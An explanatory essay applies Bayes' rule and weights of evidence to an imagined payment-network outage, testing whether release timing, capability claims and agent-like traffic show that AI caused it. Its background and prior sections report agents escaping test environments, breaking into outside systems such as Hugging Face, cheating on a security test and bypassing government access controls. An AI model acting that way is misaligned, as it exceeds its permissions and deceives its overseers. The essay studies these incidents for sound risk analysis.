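# Combining weak timing signals into a Bayesian case that an AI system caused a disaster

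## Background: prior odds, likelihood ratios and what "AI caused it" can mean

After a sudden large failure in a technical system, people look for the cause among whatever happened just before it. In 2026 that often includes AI, because new models come out frequently and AI agents (programs built on such models that carry out tasks on their own, with software tools and often an internet connection) have broken into systems they had no permission to enter. If a new model comes out on Monday and a bank's systems go down on Thursday, someone will connect the two. Bayesian reasoning, which uses probability theory to work out how far evidence should change a belief, is a way to judge how strongly one such coincidence, or several together, supports the claim that AI was the cause.

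Take an imagined case. On a weekday morning a country's payment network stops. Card terminals reject purchases, transfers hang, and the operator cannot yet say why. Nobody has a log that points to a cause. What people do have is three signals:

- R: a developer released a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in the preceding seven days.
- C: someone reported a jump in AI capability in the same window.
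- T: network monitors saw traffic resembling AI agents.

Every number in this case is a stipulation, picked so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

### Three hypotheses, and a fourth that timing cannot reach

"AI caused it" can mean at least two things. Direct AI causation means that an AI system's own actions produced the harm, whether or not the system or anyone else intended it. An agent that deletes the network's routing records is a direct cause, even if a criminal pointed it at the network. Indirect AI involvement means that AI changed the conditions that led to the harm, but no AI system carried it out. For example, an AI tool finds a flaw in the payment software, the operator rushes out a patch overnight, and the patch breaks the network. The remaining hypothesis is that AI had no role, as when a certificate expires or a power supply fails.

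Direct causation is a much weaker claim than intention. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a clear example. In the spring and early summer of 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs were using an internal software store as an unauthorized message board and a route to the internet. By July 4 they had put so much load on the store that it went down. The agents caused the outage by any ordinary standard, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they intended to.

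Intention is hard to establish even with extensive evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real organizations during security tests, and attributes this largely to the models' belief that the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had partly retracted that explanation. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward the convenient conclusion, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic had complete transcripts, could re-run the models from chosen points, and could examine their internal activations. A release date is much weaker evidence of intention, because a model release last Tuesday is about equally probable whether an agent stopped the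 payments deliberately or by accident. R therefore barely helps distinguish the two, and the same is true of C and T.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its alternative, before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

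posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability or odds of the hypothesis after accounting for the evidence. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades, explains the rule with an example about causes of death. In the example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with one quarter of the men who die of something else. Turing concedes that these facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". The prior odds that a man died of heart failure are 1 to 4. Learning that he died in his bed multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7, and gives posterior odds of 2 to 3. The probability of heart failure has doubled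 from 20% to 40%, but it is still the less likely explanation.

The same calculation applies to the payment network. If we assume a 5% prior for direct AI causation, which is odds of 1 to 19, and a likelihood ratio of 4 for T, the posterior odds are 4 to 19. That is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. This example doesn't address how to estimate the likelihood ratio.

Counting cases gives the same answer and may be easier to trust. Suppose AI agents caused 50 of 1,000 payment failures like this one. Monitors saw agent-like traffic in 40 of those 50 failures (80%) and in 190 of the other 950 (20%). Agents therefore caused 40 of the 230 failures with such traffic, or about 17%. The likelihood ratio is 4, but most failures with the traffic still had other causes because agents caused so few of the 1,000.

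Multiplying many likelihood ratios is tedious, so Turing's group at Bletchley Park added their logarithms instead. *Weight of Evidence*, a survey by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing there, defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the same quantity as the likelihood ratio here. With base-10 logarithms the unit is the ban, and a tenth of a ban is a deciban. Good thought a deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, which equals about 3 decibans.

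T therefore adds 6 decibans, or 2 bits, of evidence. The prior odds of 1 to 19 are about −12.8 decibans, where zero is even odds. T raises this to −6.8, so a signal that sounds damning moves the case a bit less than half of the way to even odds.

### The ratio depends on the alternatives

A likelihood ratio depends on the hypotheses being compared as well as on the evidence. The ratio of 4 compares direct causation with a mixture of all the alternatives. Suppose that the other 95% of prior probability splits into 19% for indirect involvement and 76% for no AI role. Suppose also that T is more common with indirect involvement than with no AI role, because agents searching for flaws would both produce the traffic and prompt the hurried patch.

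| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of seeing T | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI causation | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 17% |
| Indirect AI involvement | 19% | 40% | 7.6% | 33% |
| No AI role | 76% | 15% | 11.4% | 50% |

The likelihood ratio from T for direct causation is 5.3 against no AI role and 2 against indirect involvement. The ratio of 4 against both alternatives together comes from averaging the probability of T under each, weighted by their priors. If those priors had been equal, the same traffic would have given a ratio of 2.9.

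The last column also shows why the wording matters. Adding 17% and 33% gives a 50% chance that "AI caused it", but the 33% is the probability that a person shipped a bad patch.

An unlisted hypothesis can also undermine the calculation. Turing admitted that another of his examples, about a suspicious pair of letters in three enciphered messages, was partly fallacious because it allowed for only two possibilities when there were endless others. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, explains that adding a new hypothesis leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged but changes all their absolute probabilities. In the payment case, a new hypothesis can also change the likelihood ratio. If the operator's own customer-service agents turn out to produce this kind of traffic every morning, T becomes about equally probable under every hypothesis, so its ratio drops to 1 and the probability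 stays at 5%.

### Where a prior could come from

The posterior depends heavily on the 5% prior. With the same ratio of 4, a prior of 1% gives about 4%, and a prior of 20% gives 50%. D'Agostini advises varying the prior over a believable range to check whether the conclusion holds, and here it would not hold very well.

Good points out that the prior depends on the population one starts from. An accused person has a far smaller initial probability of guilt when treated as a random inhabitant of the world than when treated as a resident of the village where the crime happened. For a payment failure, the population might be all such failures on record, only those in 2026, or only those at operators who had given agents access to their systems. Each choice is defensible and gives a different prior. However, it would be wrong to start from "failures within a week of a model release" and then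 count R as fresh evidence, because the prior already includes the release.

Some of this will be guesswork, which Turing didn't mind. His prior for the suspicious pair of letters was one in five million, the product of two guesses and one firmer figure. A prior for this case would similarly combine estimates of how often agents reach systems like this one, how often they then do something destructive, and how often the network's backups are inadequate.

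The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 bear on the first of those. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to cheat on a security test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems.

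These incidents show that agents can enter systems nobody meant them to touch, so a prior of one in a million for direct causation would be hard to justify. They also weaken the argument that somebody would have noticed if agents were already causing failures. At the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations involved, and neither had detected the intrusion.

A rate calculated from these counts can mislead because it depends heavily on how much material was searched. Anthropic's July review found six offending runs among 141,006 test runs, or one in about 23,500. Its wider search then covered some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended with seven offending runs, or one in about 69 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold, almost entirely because Anthropic had searched far more transcripts.

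The numerator is also uncertain. OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of its 19 cases until months after they happened, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that new data showed the agents' behavior was more widespread than previously believed. OpenAI also warns readers, in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, not to treat its reports as a measure of how often misalignment occurs.

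The Hugging Face intrusion and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during security tests, in which the developers had told the models to attack something and had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also had incidents with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI both report that the models in the institute's tests had live internet access by design. Agents at work in an ordinary company have different instructions and more safeguards, which should make each one less likely to cause an incident. But there are vastly more of them, which raises the chance that at least one will.

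A bigger obstacle is that none of these incidents was as large as the shutdown of a national payment network. Estimating the rate of disasters from the rate of break-ins requires knowing what fraction of break-ins become disasters, and a list with no disasters on it can at best give a loose upper bound on that fraction.

The prior is the fraction of payment network stoppages like this one that an AI system caused. Even a perfectly accurate rate per agent run would not give that fraction, because calculating it also requires a count of ordinary failures. D'Agostini describes a related and common mistake, confusing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

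Treating the 5% prior as a share of all failures allows a rough check on it. If ordinary causes stop a given country's payment network once every two years, prior odds of 1 to 19 imply that agents stop it once every 38 years. Across 50 such countries, agents would cause slightly more than one national payment failure a year. If that figure seems too high, the prior should be below 5%.

### Conditional independence

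After multiplying the prior odds by one likelihood ratio, we can include R and C by multiplying by their ratios too, provided the signals are conditionally independent. Two signals are conditionally independent if, once someone knows whether the hypothesis is true, learning one signal gives them no information about the other.

Suppose the hypothesis is that it rained last night, and the evidence is that the pavement outside the house is wet and the barometer in the hall has dropped. If it rained, the pavement is wet whatever the barometer reads. If it didn't, a street-cleaning truck may have wetted the pavement, but the truck would not affect the barometer. The two signals are therefore approximately conditionally independent, so we can multiply their likelihood ratios. If the second signal were instead wet pavement across the road, it would add very little to the first, because on a dry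 night the same truck probably wetted both sides.

The two pavement observations are dependent only if the night was dry, but that is enough to make multiplying their likelihood ratios invalid. Turing's paper adds two more facts about the dead man, that his father also died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. The three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, which together bring the odds to about 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure. Before adding the scores, Turing says that the facts must be independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. His example may not meet this condition, because a man too frail for stairs is likely to sleep downstairs and is more likely to die in bed, whatever kills him.

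Good adds that the independence condition usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, but "not direct AI causation" is not simple because it includes both indirect AI involvement and no AI role. Two signals could be independent within each of these groups of cases and still be dependent when the groups are combined, because seeing one signal makes indirect involvement more probable, which makes the other signal more probable too.

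When the condition fails there is still a correct rule. As *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out, the weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of one plus the weight of the other given the one already counted. In ratios, for the payment network:

joint likelihood ratio = ratio of R × ratio of C given R × ratio of T given R and C

The joint likelihood ratio covers all the signals together and accounts for the dependence between them. Naively multiplying the three separate ratios ignores that dependence. This is hard to defend for R and C, because developers tend to publish a model's capability results on the day they release it.

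## What each timing signal is worth alone

We need a likelihood ratio for each of R, C and T before asking how they depend on each other. Each ratio compares how often the signal precedes failures that agents caused with how often it precedes other failures. The second frequency is easier to estimate. Expired certificates and broken power supplies have nothing to do with AI companies' schedules, so the chance of seeing the signal before such a failure is about the same as on any other day. Failures with indirect AI involvement are an exception and raise the figure somewhat. The first frequency is mostly guesswork, because nobody has a list of agent-caused failures to count from.

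However, the easier number alone limits the ratio. No probability exceeds 1, so if a signal precedes a fraction p of the other failures, its ratio can't be higher than 1/p. A signal that precedes half of them has a ratio of at most 2, even if it precedes every failure that agents cause.

### Release timing

R depends on how often developers release frontier models, which depends on what counts as a frontier model. Here, a release is the day OpenAI, Anthropic or Google makes a new large language model generally available. Mid-sized models such as Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash count, but image models, voice models and small, cheap language models such as Claude Haiku don't. Several models from one developer on the same day count as one release.

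Epoch AI, a research group, lists releases up to mid-August 2026, and trackers run by two companies, DemandSphere (*Changelog*, 2026) and Evertune, cover most of the autumn. If we add November's launches and treat two new Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, as mid-sized, the rule gives 28 releases by December 5, or about 30 a year.

To turn this into a probability, suppose that releases come at random at an average rate of λ per day. Cut the w days before a failure into n equal slices. The chance of a release in any one thin slice is about λw/n, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner this approaches exp(−λw), and the chance of at least one release is

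1 − exp(−λw)

With 30 releases a year, λ is 0.082 per day. Over seven days λw is 0.575, so the chance of at least one release is 44%. (Thirty windows of seven days add up to 210 days, or 58% of a year, but they cover less than that because some overlap.) The ratio for R therefore can't exceed 1/0.44, or 2.3.

Real releases bunch together more than random ones would. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out on September 28, according to Anthropic (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. Claude Fable 5.2 and the general release of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came out on the same day in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. This makes the windows overlap more, but it has little effect on the yearly figure. Of the 339 days up to December 5, 140 (41%) fell within seven days of a release, counting the release day itself,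 which is close to the formula's 44%.

The effect is much larger in particular months. No days from March 12 to April 15 qualified, while 23 of 30 days in September did. For a failure in September, R could hardly exceed 1.3.

The window and the definition of "frontier" matter even more. Each cell below gives the chance that a random day qualifies and the highest ratio that chance allows.

| What counts as a release | Per year | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
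|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only models that set a record on Epoch AI's capability index | 6.5 | 5% (19) | 12% (8.5) | 22% (4.5) | 41% (2.4) |
| The rule above, without mid-sized models | 18 | 14% (7.3) | 29% (3.4) | 50% (2.0) | 77% (1.3) |
| The rule above | 30 | 22% (4.6) | 44% (2.3) | 68% (1.5) | 92% (1.1) |
| Every developer and model size on Epoch AI's list | 83 | 49% (2.0) | 80% (1.3) | 96% (1.0) | 99.9% (1.0) |

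Epoch AI's documentation calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at release. That definition is hard to apply when developers don't publish the compute. DemandSphere's tracker grew from 100 models to 121 between August 29 and October 8, about one addition every two days. At that rate, almost any failure would come shortly after a release.

The ratios of 8.5 and 19 in the top row are upper limits, though ratios that high would be real evidence. A stricter definition also lowers the chance of seeing the signal when an agent is to blame. An agent that breaks a payment network might well run on a model that sets no records, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which the rule above leaves out. Evertune describes that model as built for high-volume work and able to act as a helper to larger models.

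For very short windows, the formula also understates the chance of a coincidental release on weekdays, when engineers make most of the changes that break things. It gives an 8% chance of a release on any given day, but all 25 distinct release days in the count were weekdays, so the actual figure for weekdays was 10%. A seven-day window avoids this problem because it includes each day of the week once.

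It is harder to estimate how often a release precedes failures that agents did cause. Suppose that a share s of those failures happen because a release in the past week put new agents to work, while the rest could happen at any time. If 40% of arbitrary days have a release in the week before them, the chance of R given direct causation is s + (1 − s) × 0.4. The 80% used in the payment case requires s to be two thirds, which is generous. If s were a quarter, the chance would be 55% and the ratio only 1.4.

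The agents that had overloaded OpenAI's internal software store by July 4 show why s could be low. They were still in training, and the latest frontier release at the time was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on June 30. R was true and AI was the cause, but the release had nothing to do with it.

Even a release date can be debatable. Evertune lists a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners on June 26, 13 days before the general release. Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, as Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports, about two weeks before other customers could use it. Anthropic gave one model to about 40 partner organizations in April and never released it publicly. Counting limited launches as well as general ones adds at least five dates and raises the chance of R on an arbitrary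 day from 44% to 49%.

### Every release week has outages

Checking R means starting from a failure and looking back for a release. Starting from a release and looking for a failure is just as easy, and that search always finds one. ThousandEyes, a Cisco division that monitors internet and cloud networks, counted 587 outages worldwide in the week of July 13 to 19, according to Network World. The three weeks before had 516, 443 and 509.

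With hundreds of outages a week, it is easy to find some that coincide with a model release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Comcast had a 38-minute outage that afternoon, and outages in public cloud networks rose by 72% that week. But total outages fell by 14% the week before, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5. Of the four weeks, the two with a frontier release averaged 476 outages and the two without averaged 552. Four weeks are far too few to conclude that releases either cause or prevent outages.

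Most of these events are small, so the counts are little help in estimating how often a whole payment network stops. They matter because of how people choose which failure to examine. R can have a ratio of 2 only if people would have noticed the failure anyway, as they would a national payment outage. Few people outside the affected areas would care about the Comcast outage unless they were looking for something that went wrong on the day GPT-5.6 came out. If they chose the failure that way, R is certain to be true whatever the cause, so its ratio is 1.

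### Capability jumps

C requires only that someone reported a jump in AI capability, and "jump" has no agreed meaning. One option is to count any new record on a broad index as a jump. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and four models set a record on it between January and mid-August 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. That rate, 6.5 a year, is in the table's top row and gives a 12% chance of a record in any given week.

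Even this count is uncertain, because Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points and the 90% confidence interval for each model's score is about six points wide. In a second table from Epoch AI, which ranks models by how long they led the index, Fable 5 scores 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, so by those figures Fable 5 did not set a record on June 9.

A jump could also mean progress faster than the trend. Since September 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index have risen by about 14 points a year. All four models that set records in 2026 fell inside the 90% prediction band around that trend. Their scores helped determine the trend, so this isn't a strict test, but by this definition there may have been no jumps in the period.

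News reports more often rely on individual benchmarks, where changes can be very large. According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, frontier models scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model of the same name.

Part of such a leap can come from the test setup. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that models took the test in different configurations and that features such as persistent memory can change the result. DemandSphere's entry adds that OpenAI used its own adapter. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize verified 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Even 70.3% is an extraordinary rise from under 1%, but the 30-point difference between setups is larger than many jumps that make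 headlines. DemandSphere declined to record one such jump. Anthropic's own table showed Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.3% on a coding benchmark and Sonnet 5.5 at 70.6%, and DemandSphere's editors thought a changed setup was the more likely explanation.

Benchmarks also disagree, which makes it easy to find a jump or deny one by choosing which results to cite. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces new highs on tests of office work, science and legal work. But the day after the launch, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that the same model scored 62 on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

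For the payment case, the chance of C in a week without direct AI causation is 36%. By the same formula as before, this corresponds to about 23 reported jumps a year, between the 6.5 index records and the 30 releases. The chance would have been far lower a few years ago. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, so a new record just before a failure would have been an unlikely coincidence in that period.

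C's bigger weakness is that it dates the announcement, while an agent can cause damage as soon as the capability exists. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o3 was published in December 2024 and released in April 2025, nearly four months later. The same table includes test results for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. Evertune's tracker listed Gemini 3.5 Pro as in internal use at Google in May 2026. In November, a Google executive told reporters that the company's own teams had seen Gemini 4 Carbon work on engineering problems for days at a time.

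If an unreleased model stopped the payments, there is no particular reason to expect the announcement in the week before. It could come a month later or never. An investigator could allow for this by also accepting reports from the week after the failure, but that would raise the chance of C on an arbitrary date from 36% to 59% and lower the ceiling from 2.8 to 1.7.

In the payment case, C has a 68% chance if an agent was the cause. This figure uses the same reasoning as for R and assumes that half of agent-caused failures come soon after a reported jump and the rest happen at any time. The ratio is 0.68/0.36, or about 1.9.

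### Agent-like traffic

T is the only one of the three signals that comes from the network itself, so it could in principle be much stronger than the other two. Its strength depends on how well monitors can recognize an agent.

The simplest way is for the agent to identify itself by sending a name with each request, using a published range of internet addresses, or signing its requests cryptographically. A valid signature is hard to fake and shows whose agent it is, so it is far better evidence than T. But all of this is voluntary, and an agent doing something it shouldn't has little reason to cooperate.

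Monitors can also look at the rate of requests, since software can send them faster than people can. But a careful operator can slow the requests down or spread them over many addresses. A payment failure also produces fast, repetitive traffic, because shop terminals and banking apps automatically retry failed transactions. For T to count as evidence about the cause, the traffic must have started before the failure.

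Behavior is harder to disguise. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven AI browsing agents and 56 students used it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. Most agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left only a few thousandths of a second between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when it reported running on a Mac. A classifier using only this behavior scored 0.999 out of 1 at telling the agents from the students and from each other, compared with 0.82 when it used only the technical details of each visitor's browser.

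Commercial bot detection did much worse on the same agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, caught one of the seven.

The near-perfect score may not carry over to a payment network either. The classifier was tested on the same seven agents it was trained on, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. An agent that sends commands straight to a payment system doesn't type or scroll, so its monitors can use only its declared identity, request rates and request order.

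Even an excellent detector raises false alarms when it checks enough visitors. If it misclassifies one human session in 2,000, it will flag about 500 of a million human sessions in a morning as agents. T therefore has to mean that monitors saw an unusual amount of agent-like traffic, rather than any at all, and judging that requires knowing the usual amount.

That baseline is hard to estimate. In early June 2026, bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, according to PPC Land. That figure covers all automated traffic, although SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) presented it as the share from AI agents. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) attributes 52% of crawler requests that month to programs collecting training data for AI models. Wang and colleagues cite a different measure, by which bots made up 51%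 of web traffic in 2024.

Agents that click links and fill in forms are a smaller group, but their traffic rose by 7,851% in a year, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security in Fortune (2026). That is roughly an eightyfold increase, or a tripling every three months if growth was steady. At that rate, an alarm with a threshold set in January would go off constantly by summer. But the trend varies between networks. Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, found that agent traffic on its network fell in a month when overall AI bot traffic grew by 42%. The only baseline worth much for the payment network is therefore its own log from comparable mornings.

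The payment case assumes such a log exists. Suppose harmless agents produce enough traffic to count as T on 10% of mornings, and the detector raises a false alarm on another 5%. The chance of T without direct AI causation is then 15%, so its likelihood ratio can be at most 6.7. Eliminating every false alarm would raise that limit only to 10, because harmless agents would still produce T on 10% of mornings.

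The ratio falls further when monitors miss agents. The payment case assumes that monitors detect T in 60% of agent-caused failures, which gives a ratio of 0.6/0.15, or 4. If the detector caught one agent in seven and the chance of seeing T for unrelated reasons stayed at 15%, T would appear in 27% of agent-caused failures and the ratio would be 1.8, lower than the ratio for a release date.

### The ratios for the payment case

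The table gives the assumed numbers for all three signals. For T, these replace the 80% and 20% used to introduce Bayes' rule, but the likelihood ratio is still 4. The last column shows the result of updating the 5% prior on that row's signal alone.

| Signal | Chance with direct AI causation | Chance without it | Ratio if seen | Ratio if absent | Probability of direct causation if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
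| R, frontier release | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 | 10% |
| C, reported jump | 68% | 36% | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9% |
| T, agent-like traffic | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 | 17% |

R or C alone roughly doubles a small probability that AI was the cause. Both figures lean toward blaming AI, because they assume that half or more of agent-caused failures closely follow a release or a reported jump. The ratio for T depends on detection rates that an operator could measure. Until someone does, any value from 2 to 6 would be defensible.

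### Choosing the window after the event

These ratios hold only if the investigator chose the signals and windows before looking at the data. Suppose a failure comes three days after a release, and the investigator then picks a three-day window. Only 22% of days fall that close to a release, so the ratio could be as high as 4.6. But if the release had come six days before the failure, the same investigator would have picked a seven-day window, and for a longer gap, perhaps two weeks or a month. The chance that at least one of these windows contains a release is the chance for the longest, which is 92%. So if the window is left open, the ratio for a "recent" release is at most 1.1.

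Using the exact gap of three days instead of a window would require knowing how agent-caused failures are spread over the days after a release, and there are too few cases to estimate that.

Picking the developer afterwards has a similar effect. If each of the three developers makes ten releases a year, the chance that OpenAI released something in the past week is 17%, and the ceiling on the ratio is 5.7. But someone who would have been equally suspicious of Anthropic or Google has to use the chance that any of the three released something, which is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This is the original 44% apart from rounding, so the ceiling is back at 2.3.

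The problem is worst when nobody has specified in advance which signal counts. Besides a release, a jump or odd traffic, people might point to a researcher's resignation, an outage at an AI company, a leaked memo or a new kind of agent. Suppose there are ten such signals, each with the same 15% chance as T of appearing before an ordinary failure. If they are independent, at least one would appear before about 80% of ordinary failures (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and it would seem to have a likelihood ratio of 4.

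Writing down the signals and windows in advance prevents this, but few people do so for a disaster they don't expect. The alternative is to count the signals that didn't appear as well as those that did. In the payment case, a week without a release would have divided the odds of direct causation by 3, and a morning without agent-like traffic would have roughly halved them. With these numbers, the lack of a recent release is stronger evidence against direct causation than a recent release is for it, though people who find a release suspicious seldom find its absence reassuring.

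## Why the signals occur together

R, C and T can all come from one event. According to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026), on September 29, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, presented it as nearly as good as its best model at a lower price, and announced Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. If a payment network had stopped working two days later, people would have found a release, a capability claim and a likely source of agent traffic, whatever the cause of the failure.

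The links between the signals and the failure look like this, with each arrow meaning "makes more likely":

- release → published test results → C
- release → new users and agents → T
- stronger models → more software flaws found → more patches → failure
- failure → retries, failovers and broken detectors → T
- R or C → suspicion of AI → a closer search of the logs → T

All of these operate even when no AI system caused the failure. An AI system can also cause the failure directly, when a release puts new agents to work and one of them breaks the network.

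The link between R and C shows why this makes the naive product too large. Their joint likelihood ratio is how often both precede agent-caused failures, divided by how often both precede other failures. Naive multiplication puts the first figure at 54% (0.80 × 0.68) and the second at 14% (0.40 × 0.36). If releases and reported jumps tend to come together whatever the cause, both figures are too low. But the pair can't be more common than C alone, so the first figure can rise only to 68%, while the second can rise to 36%. The numerator can therefore grow by a quarter at most, and the denominator by a factor of 2.5. (If R and C went together only when an agent was to blame, the naive product would be too small instead.)

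### Releases and test results

Developers publish test results on launch day because the results are their main argument for using the new model. The payment case assumes about 30 releases and 23 reported jumps a year. If every jump came with a release, C would appear in 90% of ordinary failures that had R and in none that didn't, so someone who already knew about the release would learn almost nothing from the headline about a new record.

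In practice, the link between R and C is a little looser. Some releases bring a lower price instead of a new record, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, and OpenAI published o3's results months before releasing the model. Independent testers publish after the launch, but often within about a day, which still puts R and C in the same seven-day window.

### Traffic after a launch

The evidence that releases raise agent traffic is more mixed. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, measured OpenAI's bots on Akamai's network after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Over the rest of that month, requests from the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users rose by 65%, and requests from OpenAI's search indexer rose by 136%. Both increases were well above the trend for all AI bot traffic, which had nearly quadrupled since January, or grown about 16% a month if growth was steady. Lester doubted that the model alone explained the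 increases, because they took time to develop.

Those bots mostly read pages. Monthly traffic from agents that click and fill in forms doesn't follow model releases closely. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reported that agent traffic fell by 3.8% in July, even though Claude Sonnet 5 came out on June 30, 2026 and GPT-5.6 on July 9. It rose by 27% in August, when OpenAI closed its Atlas browser and moved its features into the ChatGPT app. HUMAN Security thought the move might explain part of a surge in traffic from ChatGPT's agent.

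Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public, on September 8. By October, agent requests on HUMAN Security's network were about eight times their August level, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. DataDome, another bot-detection company, counted 12.5 million requests from agents' browsers in August and 58.2 million in September. Even without Muse's requests, the September count was 38.7 million, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

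The largest measured jump in agent traffic came partly from Muse, a Meta product that doesn't affect R because Meta isn't one of the three developers whose releases count. But most days in September fell within a week of a release that did count, so if Muse had caused an alarm, R would usually have been present too.

This traffic also reaches the kind of pages a payment network would monitor. Checkout and payment pages received 2.1% of agent requests in August and 1.9% in October, but the total had grown eightfold, so these pages received about seven times as many requests. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from data centers and similar infrastructure, which makes them look automated, and by November 10 about half carried no cryptographic signature. A monitor could easily flag an ordinary purchase made by a customer's agent.

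Traffic may even rise before a release. PPC Land describes a surge in training crawlers in October 2025, shortly before four companies released frontier models. HUMAN Security suggested that the developers were gathering data for those models, but this is itself an inference from timing.

### From stronger models to broken patches

AI can also make the failure itself more likely without attacking anything, as when a rushed patch for an AI-found flaw breaks the network.

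Microsoft's monthly security updates show how much patching has grown. The October 2025 update had 170 fixes, a record at the time, according to Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025). The October 2026 update had 1,411, more than all of the 2025 updates combined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the increase to Microsoft's use of AI to find and fix flaws.

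Other software shows a similar rise. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalog of software flaws by November 13, 2026. Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) had forecast about 59,000 for the year. The upper end of its 90% interval was close to 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Both counts were therefore far above the central forecast but within the interval.

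It is less clear how much of that total comes from AI. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. But VulnCheck could credit only 442 entries to Anthropic and identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help in its report on the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Finders often don't say what tools they used, so these are probably undercounts. Some of the increase also comes from record-keeping changes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that two large cataloging organizations expanded their work and added old flaws. Microsoft's figures are better evidence because the company knows how it found its own bugs.

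There is less data on how often patches cause failures. Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix for things its September update broke, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws in latest Windows 11 security*. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A security specialist told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Officials blamed rushed patches for several of the US outages of November 2026.

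If each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down an important service, the chance of at least one such failure is 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,411. The true increase could be smaller, because Microsoft bundles its fixes and tests them together, or larger, because testers have less time for each fix.

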